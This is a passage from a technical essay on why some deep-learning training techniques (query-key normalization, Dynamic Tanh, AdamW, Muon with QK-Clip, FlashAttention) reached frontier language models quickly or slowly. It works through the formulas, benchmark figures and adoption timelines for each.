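Later large models use the second formula. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced a similar method to improve translation between languages with little training data. The method raised scores on all five language pairs tested, by 0.928 BLEU on average. The paper did not establish whether the method would still help with more data, so a laboratory training large models had little reason to try it.

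Google's researchers found a different reason to normalize queries and keys. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that the loss of image models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps. The attention scores had become so large that each token put nearly all its attention weight on one other token. Normalization prevented this, and the team used it in ViT-22B.

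Attention scores can grow quickly because doubling the matrices that produce the queries and the keys quadruples every score. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the doubling changes them to 8 and 0, and the attention weights go from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.9997 and 0.0003. Once the queries and keys are normalized, the size of the matrices no longer affects the scores.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the same growth in small models by raising the learning rate. Engineers could then test a remedy without first training a model with billions of parameters. Much of the 28-month lag passed before the problem appeared, because few teams in 2020 were training models large enough to need the method. It might have spread sooner if engineers had known then how to reproduce the problem in small models.

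Open language models began using QK-norm in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI used it in OLMo 2 in November 2024, followed by Google in Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Alibaba in Qwen3 in April. Moonshot AI instead limits attention scores with QK-Clip, a change to its optimizer.

Developers were still adjusting query-key normalization in 2026. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Without the normalization, the learned factors that multiply the attention scores grew before the gradients and the loss spiked. The normalization helped, but its learned gains for queries and keys multiply together and could restart the growth. The engineers removed those gains and penalized the remaining scaling coefficient.

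RMSNorm is now a standard choice in language models, and open models from 2026 typically apply it before each sub-block. Query-key normalization is also common, but less so. Closed frontier models may or may not use the same combination.

### Doing without normalization

Researchers have also tried to remove normalization. In 2019 Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma trained residual networks without it by choosing the initial parameters carefully. Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich objected that this was not a drop-in change, because an engineer would have to change how every layer's initial parameters are set.

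Dynamic Tanh, which *Transformers without Normalization* proposed in March 2025, is much easier to try. An engineer replaces each normalization layer with

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where training sets $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The idea came from noticing that layer normalization in a trained Transformer often acts like this S-shaped curve, keeping small values roughly in proportion and squashing large ones.

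Dynamic Tanh transforms each number separately, without computing an average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the values (9, 1, 3, 3) become (1.00, 0.46, 0.91, 0.91). If the 9 were 90, the other three outputs would stay the same, whereas with RMSNorm they would shrink to between 0.02 and 0.07. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derived Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm and found a related function that handles such outliers more like normalization does.

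In December 2025, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* introduced Derf, the result of a search for a better curve than Dynamic Tanh's. Derf is built on the function $\text{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, and it beat layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh in tests on images, speech and DNA sequences. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that Derf would keep a very large language model stable through a long pretraining run.

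So far the clearest use for these functions is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. *SCALAR* (2025) used Dynamic Tanh in toy language models because it acts on each number separately, which makes it easier to calculate how each part of the network affects the next. Normalization is less necessary after training than during it. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed every normalization layer from trained GPT-2 models by fine-tuning them, and the largest model's loss rose by only 0.03.

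No developer appears to have reported using Dynamic Tanh or Derf in a frontier model. RMSNorm already takes little compute, so replacing it can save little time, and a run that diverged would lose far more time than the change saved. But in October 2026, Dynamic Tanh had been public for only about a year and a half, and RMSNorm had not reached Gopher that soon after publication either.

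## Why did Adam spread quickly and its successors slowly?

Other researchers were using the optimizer Adam within two months of its publication in December 2014, and a variant of it became the standard way to train large language models. Researchers have since proposed dozens of replacements, many with claims to halve the cost of training, but very few have been used to train a known frontier model. Developers had good reason to ignore most of these claims, because the comparisons behind them often used a badly tuned version of Adam. The main exception is Muon, which went from a social-media post to a leading open-weight model in nine months. It was helped by a public speed contest, where other entrants would soon have improved on a badly tuned rival.

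### Adam's update rule

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

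With the usual values of 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.999 for $\beta_2$, $m_t$ covers roughly the last 10 steps and $v_t$ roughly the last 1,000. Both are too small at first because they start at zero, so the second line scales them up. Without this correction, the first step would be about three times as long as it should be. $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

If a parameter's gradient stays the same from step to step, $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ have the same size, and the parameter moves by about $\eta$ each step whether the gradient is 100 or 0.01. If the gradient flips between 1 and −1, $\hat m_t$ soon stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. Gradients can differ greatly in size between layers, so in plain gradient descent a learning rate that suits one layer may be far too high for another. Adam mostly removes this problem, but it has to store two extra numbers per parameter.

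### From image captions to language models

In February 2015 DeepMind used Adam in DRAW, a network that generates images, and Ba and others used it in a system that writes captions for photographs. Adam reached a leading commercial system 21 months after it was published, in September 2016, when Google's translation system used it for the first 60,000 training steps and then switched to plain gradient descent. The Transformer used Adam in June 2017, 30 months after publication, and the GPT models and BERT kept it.

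The Adam paper's abstract describes the method as "straightforward to implement" and its settings as needing little tuning. Training runs were short in 2015, so a researcher could check both claims in an afternoon. Like residual connections, Adam also solved a problem people already had, which was choosing learning rates by hand.

Image researchers adopted Adam more slowly. The residual networks of 2015 used momentum, which averages past gradients but does not divide by their size. In several 2017 experiments, Adam-like methods gave worse results on new images even when they fitted the training images well. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still recommends momentum as the baseline for the best test performance.

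Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter traced part of the gap to weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Engineers usually added it to the gradient, so Adam divided it by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with everything else, and parameters with large gradients barely shrank. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter published in November 2017, applies the decay separately:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

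OpenAI's first GPT model used this form of decay in June 2018, seven months later. DeepMind was still training Gopher with plain Adam in 2020. It compared Adam with AdamW for Gopher's successor, Chinchilla. DeepMind found that AdamW gave a better final model but overtook Adam only about 80 percent of the way through training, so a test stopped halfway would have favored Adam.

### How bad tuning creates a gain

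Suppose that AdamW with a good learning rate needs 10 billion tokens to reach a certain loss, and a new optimizer needs 9 billion. The true speed-up is 1.1 times. If a researcher copies AdamW's learning rate from an old paper and it is much too low, AdamW might need 20 billion tokens, which would make the new optimizer look 2.2 times as fast. This can happen without any cheating, because people naturally spend weeks adjusting their own method and much less time on the one they hope to beat.

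In 2020, Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig published a comparison of fifteen optimizers across more than 50,000 training runs. No optimizer won on every problem. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one, and Adam remained competitive. The tests did not include pretraining a language model.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rival optimizers. They trained Llama-style models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They ran the full search only on models of up to about half a billion parameters, and used the trend in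 those results to predict good settings for the largest models.

At 100 million parameters, the fastest optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion they were about 1.1 times as fast, and the models did no better on benchmarks (an average of 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW). Wen and colleagues list ten speed-up claims from earlier papers, of which eight were a factor of 2 and one was a factor of 3. Several of those papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and raising the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so the learning rate alone could account for a claimed twofold speed-up.

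Using the same settings for every optimizer is also unfair, because the best settings differ. Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers found by automated search, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. The researchers who introduced Sophia, a 2023 optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which favoured an unusually low rate. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below half a billion parameters.

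A laboratory reading these papers would therefore have faced many claims of a twofold gain, most of them false, with no easy way to tell which were true, so keeping AdamW was reasonable. Google did adopt Adafactor, published in 2018, and used it for T5 and PaLM. Adafactor stored much less data per parameter than Adam, a benefit that was easy to verify.

### How Muon changes the update

Keller Jordan described Muon in a post on X in October 2024. AdamW treats a layer's matrix of parameters as a list of separate numbers, but Muon works on the matrix as a whole. It first keeps a running sum of gradients, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

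$$M_t = U \Sigma V^\top$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Muon replaces them all with 1, which gives the update $O_t = UV^\top$. This is what orthogonalizing the update means. Consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient's singular values are 10 and 0.1, so one direction is a hundred times as strong as the other. If the gradient stayed like this, Adam would move all four entries by the same amount, and the weaker direction would vanish from the update. Muon's update is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which gives both directions equal strength.

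Computing the singular values exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead scales $M_t$ down to get $X_0$ and repeats

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k$$

five times, with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Each repetition turns a singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. A value that starts at 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. This is only roughly 1, but greater precision does not seem to help. The repetition uses only matrix multiplication, which chips do very fast, and works in 16-bit numbers. Muon does not suit every parameter, so developers still use AdamW for the input and output layers and for anything that is not a matrix.

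The usual explanation for Muon's performance is that weak directions matter for learning and other optimizers neglect them. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Muon is Not That Special*. They found that random or even inverted singular values worked just as well.

### A speed contest, then Moonshot

The first good evidence for Muon came from a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs as quickly as possible. The starting record, from May 2024, was 45 minutes. Jordan cut this to 31.4 minutes, partly by tuning the learning rate, and then to 24.9 minutes by switching from AdamW to Muon. Seven people set the next twelve records, all using Muon.

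A contest like this largely solves the tuning problem. A Muon step takes slightly longer than an AdamW step, so anyone who found settings that made AdamW learn as much from each token could have taken the record by switching back to it. But the contest could not show whether Muon would work in a model thousands of times larger.

Engineers at Moonshot AI tested that next. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more data, because some parameters kept growing. Adding AdamW's weight decay stopped this. They also found that the size of Muon's update depends on the shape of the matrix. An update for an $A \times B$ matrix normally has $\min(A,B)$ singular values of 1, so the squares of its $AB$ entries add up to $\min(A,B)$ and the typical entry has size

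$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{AB}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}$$

Large matrices therefore got updates that were too small. The new rule was

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\;O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

which makes the typical entry 0.2 for any shape, about the same as in AdamW. A developer can then keep the learning rate and weight decay already chosen for AdamW. This probably mattered a great deal for adoption, because it spared other laboratories a new search for settings. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the same reason for rescaling Muon's updates, and PyTorch now offers this adjustment as an option in its own version of Muon.

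In tests on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, Muon needed about 52 percent as much compute as AdamW. Liu and colleagues then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, and trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight scored 37.2 on a programming test and the AdamW model scored 29.3, but their MMLU scores were nearly equal, at 60.4 and 60.2.

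They also found that fine-tuning with Muon worked best on models pretrained with Muon, which made gradual adoption harder. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model pretrained and fine-tuned with Muon scored 68.0, while a model pretrained with AdamW scored 62.1 after fine-tuning with Muon and 64.6 after fine-tuning with AdamW. So a laboratory could not get much from Muon by applying it to a model already pretrained with AdamW, and had to wait for its next pretraining run.

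### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025. In a smaller test run with plain Muon, attention scores had quickly exceeded 1,000. Scores this large can destabilize training, as Google researchers had found with their image models. Google's remedy, query-key normalization, was unsuitable for K2 because its multi-head latent attention never computes the full keys during inference.

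QK-Clip shrinks the matrices that cause the problem instead. An attention layer has several heads, which each compute their own scores. If a head's largest score $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, QK-Clip rescales that head's query and key matrices after the optimizer's step:

$$W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_k$$

Moonshot set $\tau$ to 100. If the largest score is 400, each matrix shrinks by half and the score falls to 100. In K2, the software rescales only the parts that belong to a single head. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in the whole run of 15.5 trillion tokens.

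High scores are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 in a finished Qwen model, and fine-tuning with either optimizer hardly changed them, so QK-Clip was unnecessary there. DeepSeek's engineers did not need QK-Clip for DeepSeek-V4 either, because they normalize the queries and keys directly.

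| Use of Muon | Date | Months since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-contest record | October 2024 | 0 |
| Moonlight (16 billion parameters) | February 2025 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 9 |
| GLM-4.5, from Z.ai | July 2025 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | by June 2026 | up to 20 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 21 |

All of these large models are open-weight and come from three Chinese companies, which are still refining the method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that orthogonalizing each head's query matrix separately worked better than treating all the heads as one matrix, and that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 found the same. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic train with Muon, so it may have reached a closed frontier model in less than nine months, or it may not have reached one yet.

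Of the nine months to K2, four went to testing Muon at moderate size and five to everything after that, including QK-Clip, pretraining and post-training. Moonshot could move this fast because the contest had already dealt with the most common reason for doubt, and because the change needed no new hardware and few new settings. Muon also stores one running average per parameter, while Adam stores two. Timing must have helped too, since Moonshot had a large new model to train just as its tests ended.

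The idea behind Muon is much older than Muon itself. David Carlson and colleagues orthogonalized gradients in 2015, and Mark Tuddenham and colleagues did so again in 2022. Counting from 2015 makes the lag about ten years. But laboratories had little reason to try these earlier versions, because Carlson's group did not use momentum, which Muon needs for its best results, and a well-tuned standard momentum method beat the new optimizer in the 2022 paper.

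### How large is the gain at scale?

Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but they trained no model larger than 1.2 billion parameters. Essential AI found in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, a speed-up factor of about 1.1 to 1.2, far below Moonshot's factor of almost 2.

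Moonshot's own curves also suggest that the gain shrinks as compute grows. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss at compute $C$ as $2.506\,C^{-0.052}$ for Muon and $2.608\,C^{-0.054}$ for AdamW, so AdamW's loss falls slightly faster. Extending both curves to K2's roughly $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP gives Muon a speed-up of about 1.4 times. This estimate is very rough, because rounding in the exponents alone would allow anything from 1.2 to 1.7.

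Part of the disagreement comes from batch size, since a test with small batches would miss Muon's advantage at larger ones. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimizers on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. This is useful at the frontier because larger batches allow training on the same data in fewer serial steps.

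A better base model may also not stay better after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that small models pretrained with Muon did better after fine-tuning when pretraining data was limited, but those pretrained with AdamW did better when there was enough data. The switch came at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. The main results are for models with only 60 million parameters, so they may not apply to models like K2. The largest runs in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* used about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a sixtieth of K2's compute. No developer has published a full-size frontier run with each optimizer.

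## Why was FlashAttention taken up within months?

FlashAttention is a faster way to compute attention on a graphics chip. It gives the same result as the ordinary method, apart from rounding, so laboratories could test it quickly. Tri Dao and colleagues published it on 27 May 2022 and entered it in a public speed contest the next month. Within about six months, engineers had built it into PyTorch and into Nvidia's library for training large language models. Adapting it to new chips has taken longer. The versions that made good use of Nvidia's H100 and B200 each came out well over a year after the chip did.

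### Why ordinary attention is slow

For a text of $N$ tokens, an attention head has a query, a key and a value for each token. These form three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Leaving out a scaling factor, the ordinary method computes

$$S = QK^\top, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

where the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. $S$ and $P$ have $N^2$ entries each, which makes them far larger than the other matrices. In GPT-2, for example, $N$ is 1,024 and $d$ is 64.

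A graphics chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one close to the units that do the calculations. On Nvidia's A100, the large memory moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. The small one moves about 19 terabytes per second, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it. Ordinary attention writes $S$ to the large memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes $P$, and reads $P$ back for the last multiplication.

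The softmax does only a few operations on each entry, and each entry takes two bytes to read and two to write. In the time the A100 takes to move one byte, it can do about ten ordinary operations, or more than 150 as part of a matrix multiplication. Its arithmetic units therefore spend much of their time waiting for data.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) compared FlashAttention with ordinary attention on a medium-sized GPT-2. Ordinary attention moved 40.3 gigabytes to and from the GPU's large memory and took 41.7 milliseconds. Moving that much data at 1.5 terabytes per second would take about 27 of those milliseconds. FlashAttention did 13 percent more arithmetic but moved only 4.4 gigabytes, and it took 7.3 milliseconds.

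### Tiles and a running softmax

FlashAttention loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into the fast memory, computes their scores, uses them immediately and moves on to the next block. It therefore never writes $S$ or $P$ to the large memory.

The softmax makes it difficult to process a row in blocks because every weight depends on the whole row. Software first subtracts the row's largest score from every score, since the exponentials could otherwise become too large for the computer to represent. It then takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials to get the weight. Neither the largest score nor the sum is known until the last block has been read.

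FlashAttention gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far ($m$), the sum of exponentials ($\ell$) and the unfinished output ($o$). When a new block arrives with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the update is

$$m' = \max(m,\, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

and after the last block the output is $o/\ell$. The factor $e^{m-m'}$ corrects the earlier sums whenever a larger score turns up. (This is the form in FlashAttention-2. The original divided by $\ell$ after every block.)

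Suppose the first block has scores 2 and 1 with values 10 and 20. Then $m = 2$, $\ell = 1.37$ and $o = 17.36$. The second block has scores 4 and 0 with values 30 and 40. The new maximum is 4, so the old sums are multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. Adding the second block's terms gives $\ell = 1.20$ and $o = 33.08$, so the output is $o/\ell = 27.5$. A softmax over all four scores at once gives the same answer.

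If the fast memory holds $M$ numbers, FlashAttention's traffic to the large memory grows as $N^2d^2/M$, compared with $N^2$ for ordinary attention on long texts. With $d = 64$ and $M = 50{,}000$, $d^2/M$ is about one twelfth. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of fast memory.

### Recomputing instead of storing

The backward pass, which computes the gradients in training, normally needs $S$ and $P$ again. Storing them would use up the memory that the tiles had saved. FlashAttention-2 keeps only the output and one number per row, $L_i = m_i + \log \ell_i$, and rebuilds each tile of weights when it needs them:

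$$P_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - L_i}$$

The gradient of the softmax also seems to require a sum along the whole row. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to output row $o_i$, the gradient with respect to a score is

$$P_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j - D_i), \qquad D_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j) = g_i \cdot o_i$$

The last step works because $\sum_j P_{ij}v_j$ is the output row, which the software has already stored, so a sum over $N$ tokens becomes a product of two short vectors.

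Recomputing results instead of storing them usually saves memory but takes longer. In FlashAttention it saves both memory and time, because the chip can recalculate a tile of the attention matrix faster than it can fetch it from memory.

As an example of the memory saved, take 16 texts of 4,096 tokens each and 8 attention heads. That makes 128 score matrices, and at two bytes per entry they fill

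$$128 \times 4{,}096^2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 4.3\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

Dao and colleagues found that, with this set-up, ordinary attention in PyTorch used 17,024 megabytes of memory, about four times as much as one set of score matrices, and FlashAttention used 836. At 8,192 tokens, ordinary attention no longer fitted on a 40-gigabyte chip, while FlashAttention needed 1,672 megabytes.

### What was already known

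The main ideas in FlashAttention were older than the paper. Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein described the running softmax in 2018. In December 2021, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats used it to compute attention in blocks and recomputed the weights in the backward pass, so their method, like FlashAttention, avoided storing the full attention matrices.

Rabe and Staats were trying to reduce peak memory use, not memory traffic. Their method kept a separate temporary output for each block and combined the outputs at the end, whereas FlashAttention updates a single output as it processes each block. According to Dao and colleagues, FlashAttention was two to four times as fast as ordinary attention, while the earlier method was about as fast or slightly slower.

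Dao's group also had a good kernel to start from, Nvidia's FMHA, which already did the whole attention calculation by itself. Nearly all BERT entries on Nvidia chips in the MLPerf contest used it. But FMHA ran only on the A100, supported only one head size and handled at most 512 tokens. For texts that short, FlashAttention was between 4 percent slower and 8 percent faster than FMHA.

Counting the adoption lag from 2018 instead of from FlashAttention would add four years, but as with the LSTM, much of that time went into further invention. In 2018, Milakov and Gimelshein published a way to compute a softmax, but installing it would not by itself have made training faster.

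### The first six months

MLPerf is a benchmark contest in which companies and researchers submit training times for standard models. Nvidia's record-setting BERT-large program from MLPerf 1.1 took 20.0 minutes on eight A100s, averaged over ten runs. With FlashAttention, training took 17.4 minutes, which makes it 15 percent faster. The gains on GPT-2 were larger:

| Training time in days | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
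|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 | 11.5 | 6.9 |

The paper's headline threefold speed-up is measured against the widely used Hugging Face software. The speed-up over Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for training large models, was about 1.7 times. That figure is more relevant to a frontier laboratory, which would already have been using well-optimized software, and it is still a large gain for changing one kernel.

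The developers kept a public list of users, *FlashAttention adoption*, covering roughly the first six months. It includes PyTorch's built-in Transformer module, Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed, the research library GPT-NeoX and FasterTransformer, Nvidia's software for running trained models. In the MLPerf benchmark round of November 2022, Nvidia used techniques from FlashAttention to speed up its own BERT program. Phil Tillet of OpenAI had written another version in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels.

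A list like this shows that the technique was available, but it doesn't show that anyone trained a frontier model with it. Tillet's version suggests that people at OpenAI understood the method by then, not that OpenAI was training with it. The first LLaMA, an open-weight model released in February 2023, is firmer evidence, because Meta trained it using an implementation that combined Rabe and Staats's approach with FlashAttention's backward pass.

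### Six months or twenty-four?

The 24-month lag that lambpetros gives for FlashAttention doesn't contradict the developers' list, because the two use different end points:

| End point | Date | Months since publication |
|---|---|---|
| First MLPerf entry | June 2022 | 1 |
| Part of major libraries | late 2022 | about 6 |
| Use in LLaMA | February 2023 | 9 |
| FlashAttention-2 in PyTorch | January 2024 | 20 |
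| "Standard practice", by lambpetros's account | May 2024 | 24 |

The January 2024 date is for FlashAttention-2, which was then only six months old. PyTorch had already included the original for more than a year. The models that lambpetros cites for May 2024 show only that the technique was standard by then. Their developers must have chosen their kernels months earlier, and Dao's *FlashAttention-2*, from July 2023, already described the original as having "wide adoption in large-scale training and inference". FlashAttention probably became the default well before the 24 months were up.

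### Did exactness make the difference?

An engineer can check an exact kernel by running it and the old one on the same inputs, comparing the outputs and gradients, and timing both. Small rounding differences remain because FlashAttention adds numbers tile by tile, in a different order. The check takes hours, whereas testing a new kind of layer can take weeks of training. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with each of the three programs in the table above, and the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.2 each time.

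Because FlashAttention computes attention exactly, it also removes most of the wait before adoption. A model's parameters work the same way with either kernel, so a developer can switch kernels on a finished model, or in principle halfway through a training run. Several programs on the developers' list, including image generators that became up to twice as fast, only run finished models.

The approximate attention methods of 2019 to 2021 had neither advantage. Linformer compresses the keys and values into a fixed number of vectors, and Reformer compares only tokens that a hashing step has grouped together. The amount of arithmetic they do grows roughly in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$, but this did not always make them faster. The table gives Dao and colleagues' times in milliseconds for a forward and backward pass.

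| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention (PyTorch) | 2.35 | 8.29 | 124.19 |
| Reformer | 14.60 | 28.74 | 116.34 |
| Linformer | 1.55 | 1.60 | 8.04 |
| FlashAttention | 0.95 | 2.55 | 37.49 |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 0.45 | 0.89 | 4.12 |

Reformer was slower than standard attention at the text lengths most models used at the time. Linformer was much faster, but in a set of tests with longer inputs it averaged 54.9 percent accuracy, against 59.3 for a standard Transformer. Another method, linear attention, was 2.3 times as fast as the standard Transformer and scored 59.6. But scores on these tests depend heavily on tuning and are weak evidence of how well a method would work in a large language model. A laboratory would have needed its own long training runs to find out whether linear attention was good enough. As far as Dao knew in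 2023, most large runs still used standard attention.

Block-sparse FlashAttention, in the last row of the table, is the best test of the explanation. It skips some of the tiles, which makes it approximate. It was introduced in the same paper as the exact version, was about nine times as fast at 4,096 tokens, and scored almost the same on the long-input tests (59.6 against 59.8). Yet none of the entries on the developers' list mentions it. That is what one would expect if users cared a lot about exactness, but this one comparison can't settle the matter, because shorter texts also gave people less reason to want the approximate version.

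Exactness alone was not enough for quick adoption, since Rabe and Staats's method was also exact but offered no gain in speed. Nor is exactness always necessary, as grouped-query attention changes the model and still reached Llama 2 within two months. Dao and colleagues warned that writing a kernel like FlashAttention's takes "significant engineering effort", but they did most of that work once and published the code, so adopters did not have to repeat it.

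Developers have since become more willing to change the calculation itself. lambpetros describes Qwen3-Next, for example, as a mixture of linear and gated attention.

### New chips, new kernels

The original FlashAttention reached only 25 to 40 percent of the A100's theoretical top speed, while optimized matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90 percent. FlashAttention-2 raised this to between 50 and 73 percent. Dao removed some of the operations that are not matrix multiplications, which each take the A100 about 16 times as long as one that is. He also divided long texts among more of the chip's processors, so that fewer processors sat idle when a batch contained only a few texts.

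On the next chip, the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached just 35 percent of the chip's maximum speed. It used an older instruction for multiplying matrices, which could reach only about two thirds of that maximum, and computing exponentials also slowed it down. *FlashAttention-3* explains that the H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. With $d = 128$, attention needs one exponential for every 512 matrix operations, so the exponentials take half as long as all the multiplication. FlashAttention-3 alternates between two blocks, so the chip computes exponentials for one while it multiplies matrices for the other. This change and the H100's new matrix instructions brought attention up to 75 percent of the chip's maximum speed.

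On the B200, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, matrix multiplication is about twice as fast again but exponentials are not. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculated how long each takes for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with $d = 128$. Each of the chip's processors does 8,192 matrix operations or 16 exponentials per clock cycle, so

$$\text{multiplication: } \frac{4 \times 128^3}{8{,}192} = 1{,}024\ \text{cycles}, \qquad \text{exponentials: } \frac{128^2}{16} = 1{,}024\ \text{cycles}.$$

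Their kernel computes some of the exponentials on other units, using a polynomial. It splits the exponent into a whole number $n$ and a fraction $f$, so that $2^x = 2^n \cdot 2^f$, and approximates

$$2^f \approx 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f^2 + 0.0771f^3.$$

For $f = 0.5$ this gives 1.4141, where the true value is 1.4142. The error is under 0.01 percent, while storing the result in bfloat16 adds an error of up to 0.4 percent, so the method is still exact for practical purposes. FlashAttention-3's option of using 8-bit numbers does give up some accuracy for speed, and a developer would have to test its effect on training.

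| Chip | Announced | Version | Months after announcement | Share of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | FlashAttention-2, July 2023 | 38 | 50–73% |
| H100 | March 2022 | FlashAttention-3, July 2024 | 28 | up to 75% |
| B200 | March 2024 | FlashAttention-4, March 2026 | 24 | up to 71% |

These waits are upper limits. Customers received the chips some months after each announcement, and the A100's wait includes the two years before FlashAttention existed. The first code for FlashAttention-4 came out about 16 months after the B200's announcement, eight months before the developers' blog post *FlashAttention-4*.

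Users also had alternatives such as Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, which used the H100's new features before FlashAttention-3 appeared. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was at most 1.3 times as fast as one version of cuDNN, and later versions of cuDNN caught up after adopting many of FlashAttention-4's techniques.

How much a laboratory loses by waiting for the faster kernel depends on how much of a training step is attention. If attention takes a fifth of the step, going from 35 to 75 percent of top speed cuts it to about 9 percent of the old step time and makes the whole step about 1.12 times as fast. That is worth having in a run that lasts months, but a laboratory would not put off buying new chips until the kernel was ready.

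New kernels are necessary partly because Nvidia changes the instructions as well as the speeds. The H100's matrix instructions do not run on the B200, so FlashAttention-3 could not be reused unchanged. Even chips of the same generation differ. *MpFA* (2026) notes that kernels for Blackwell gaming cards cannot make full use of the data-centre versions. Zadouri and colleagues have made the next rewrite somewhat easier by writing their kernel in a language embedded in Python, which compiles 20 to 30 times faster than the C++ approach.

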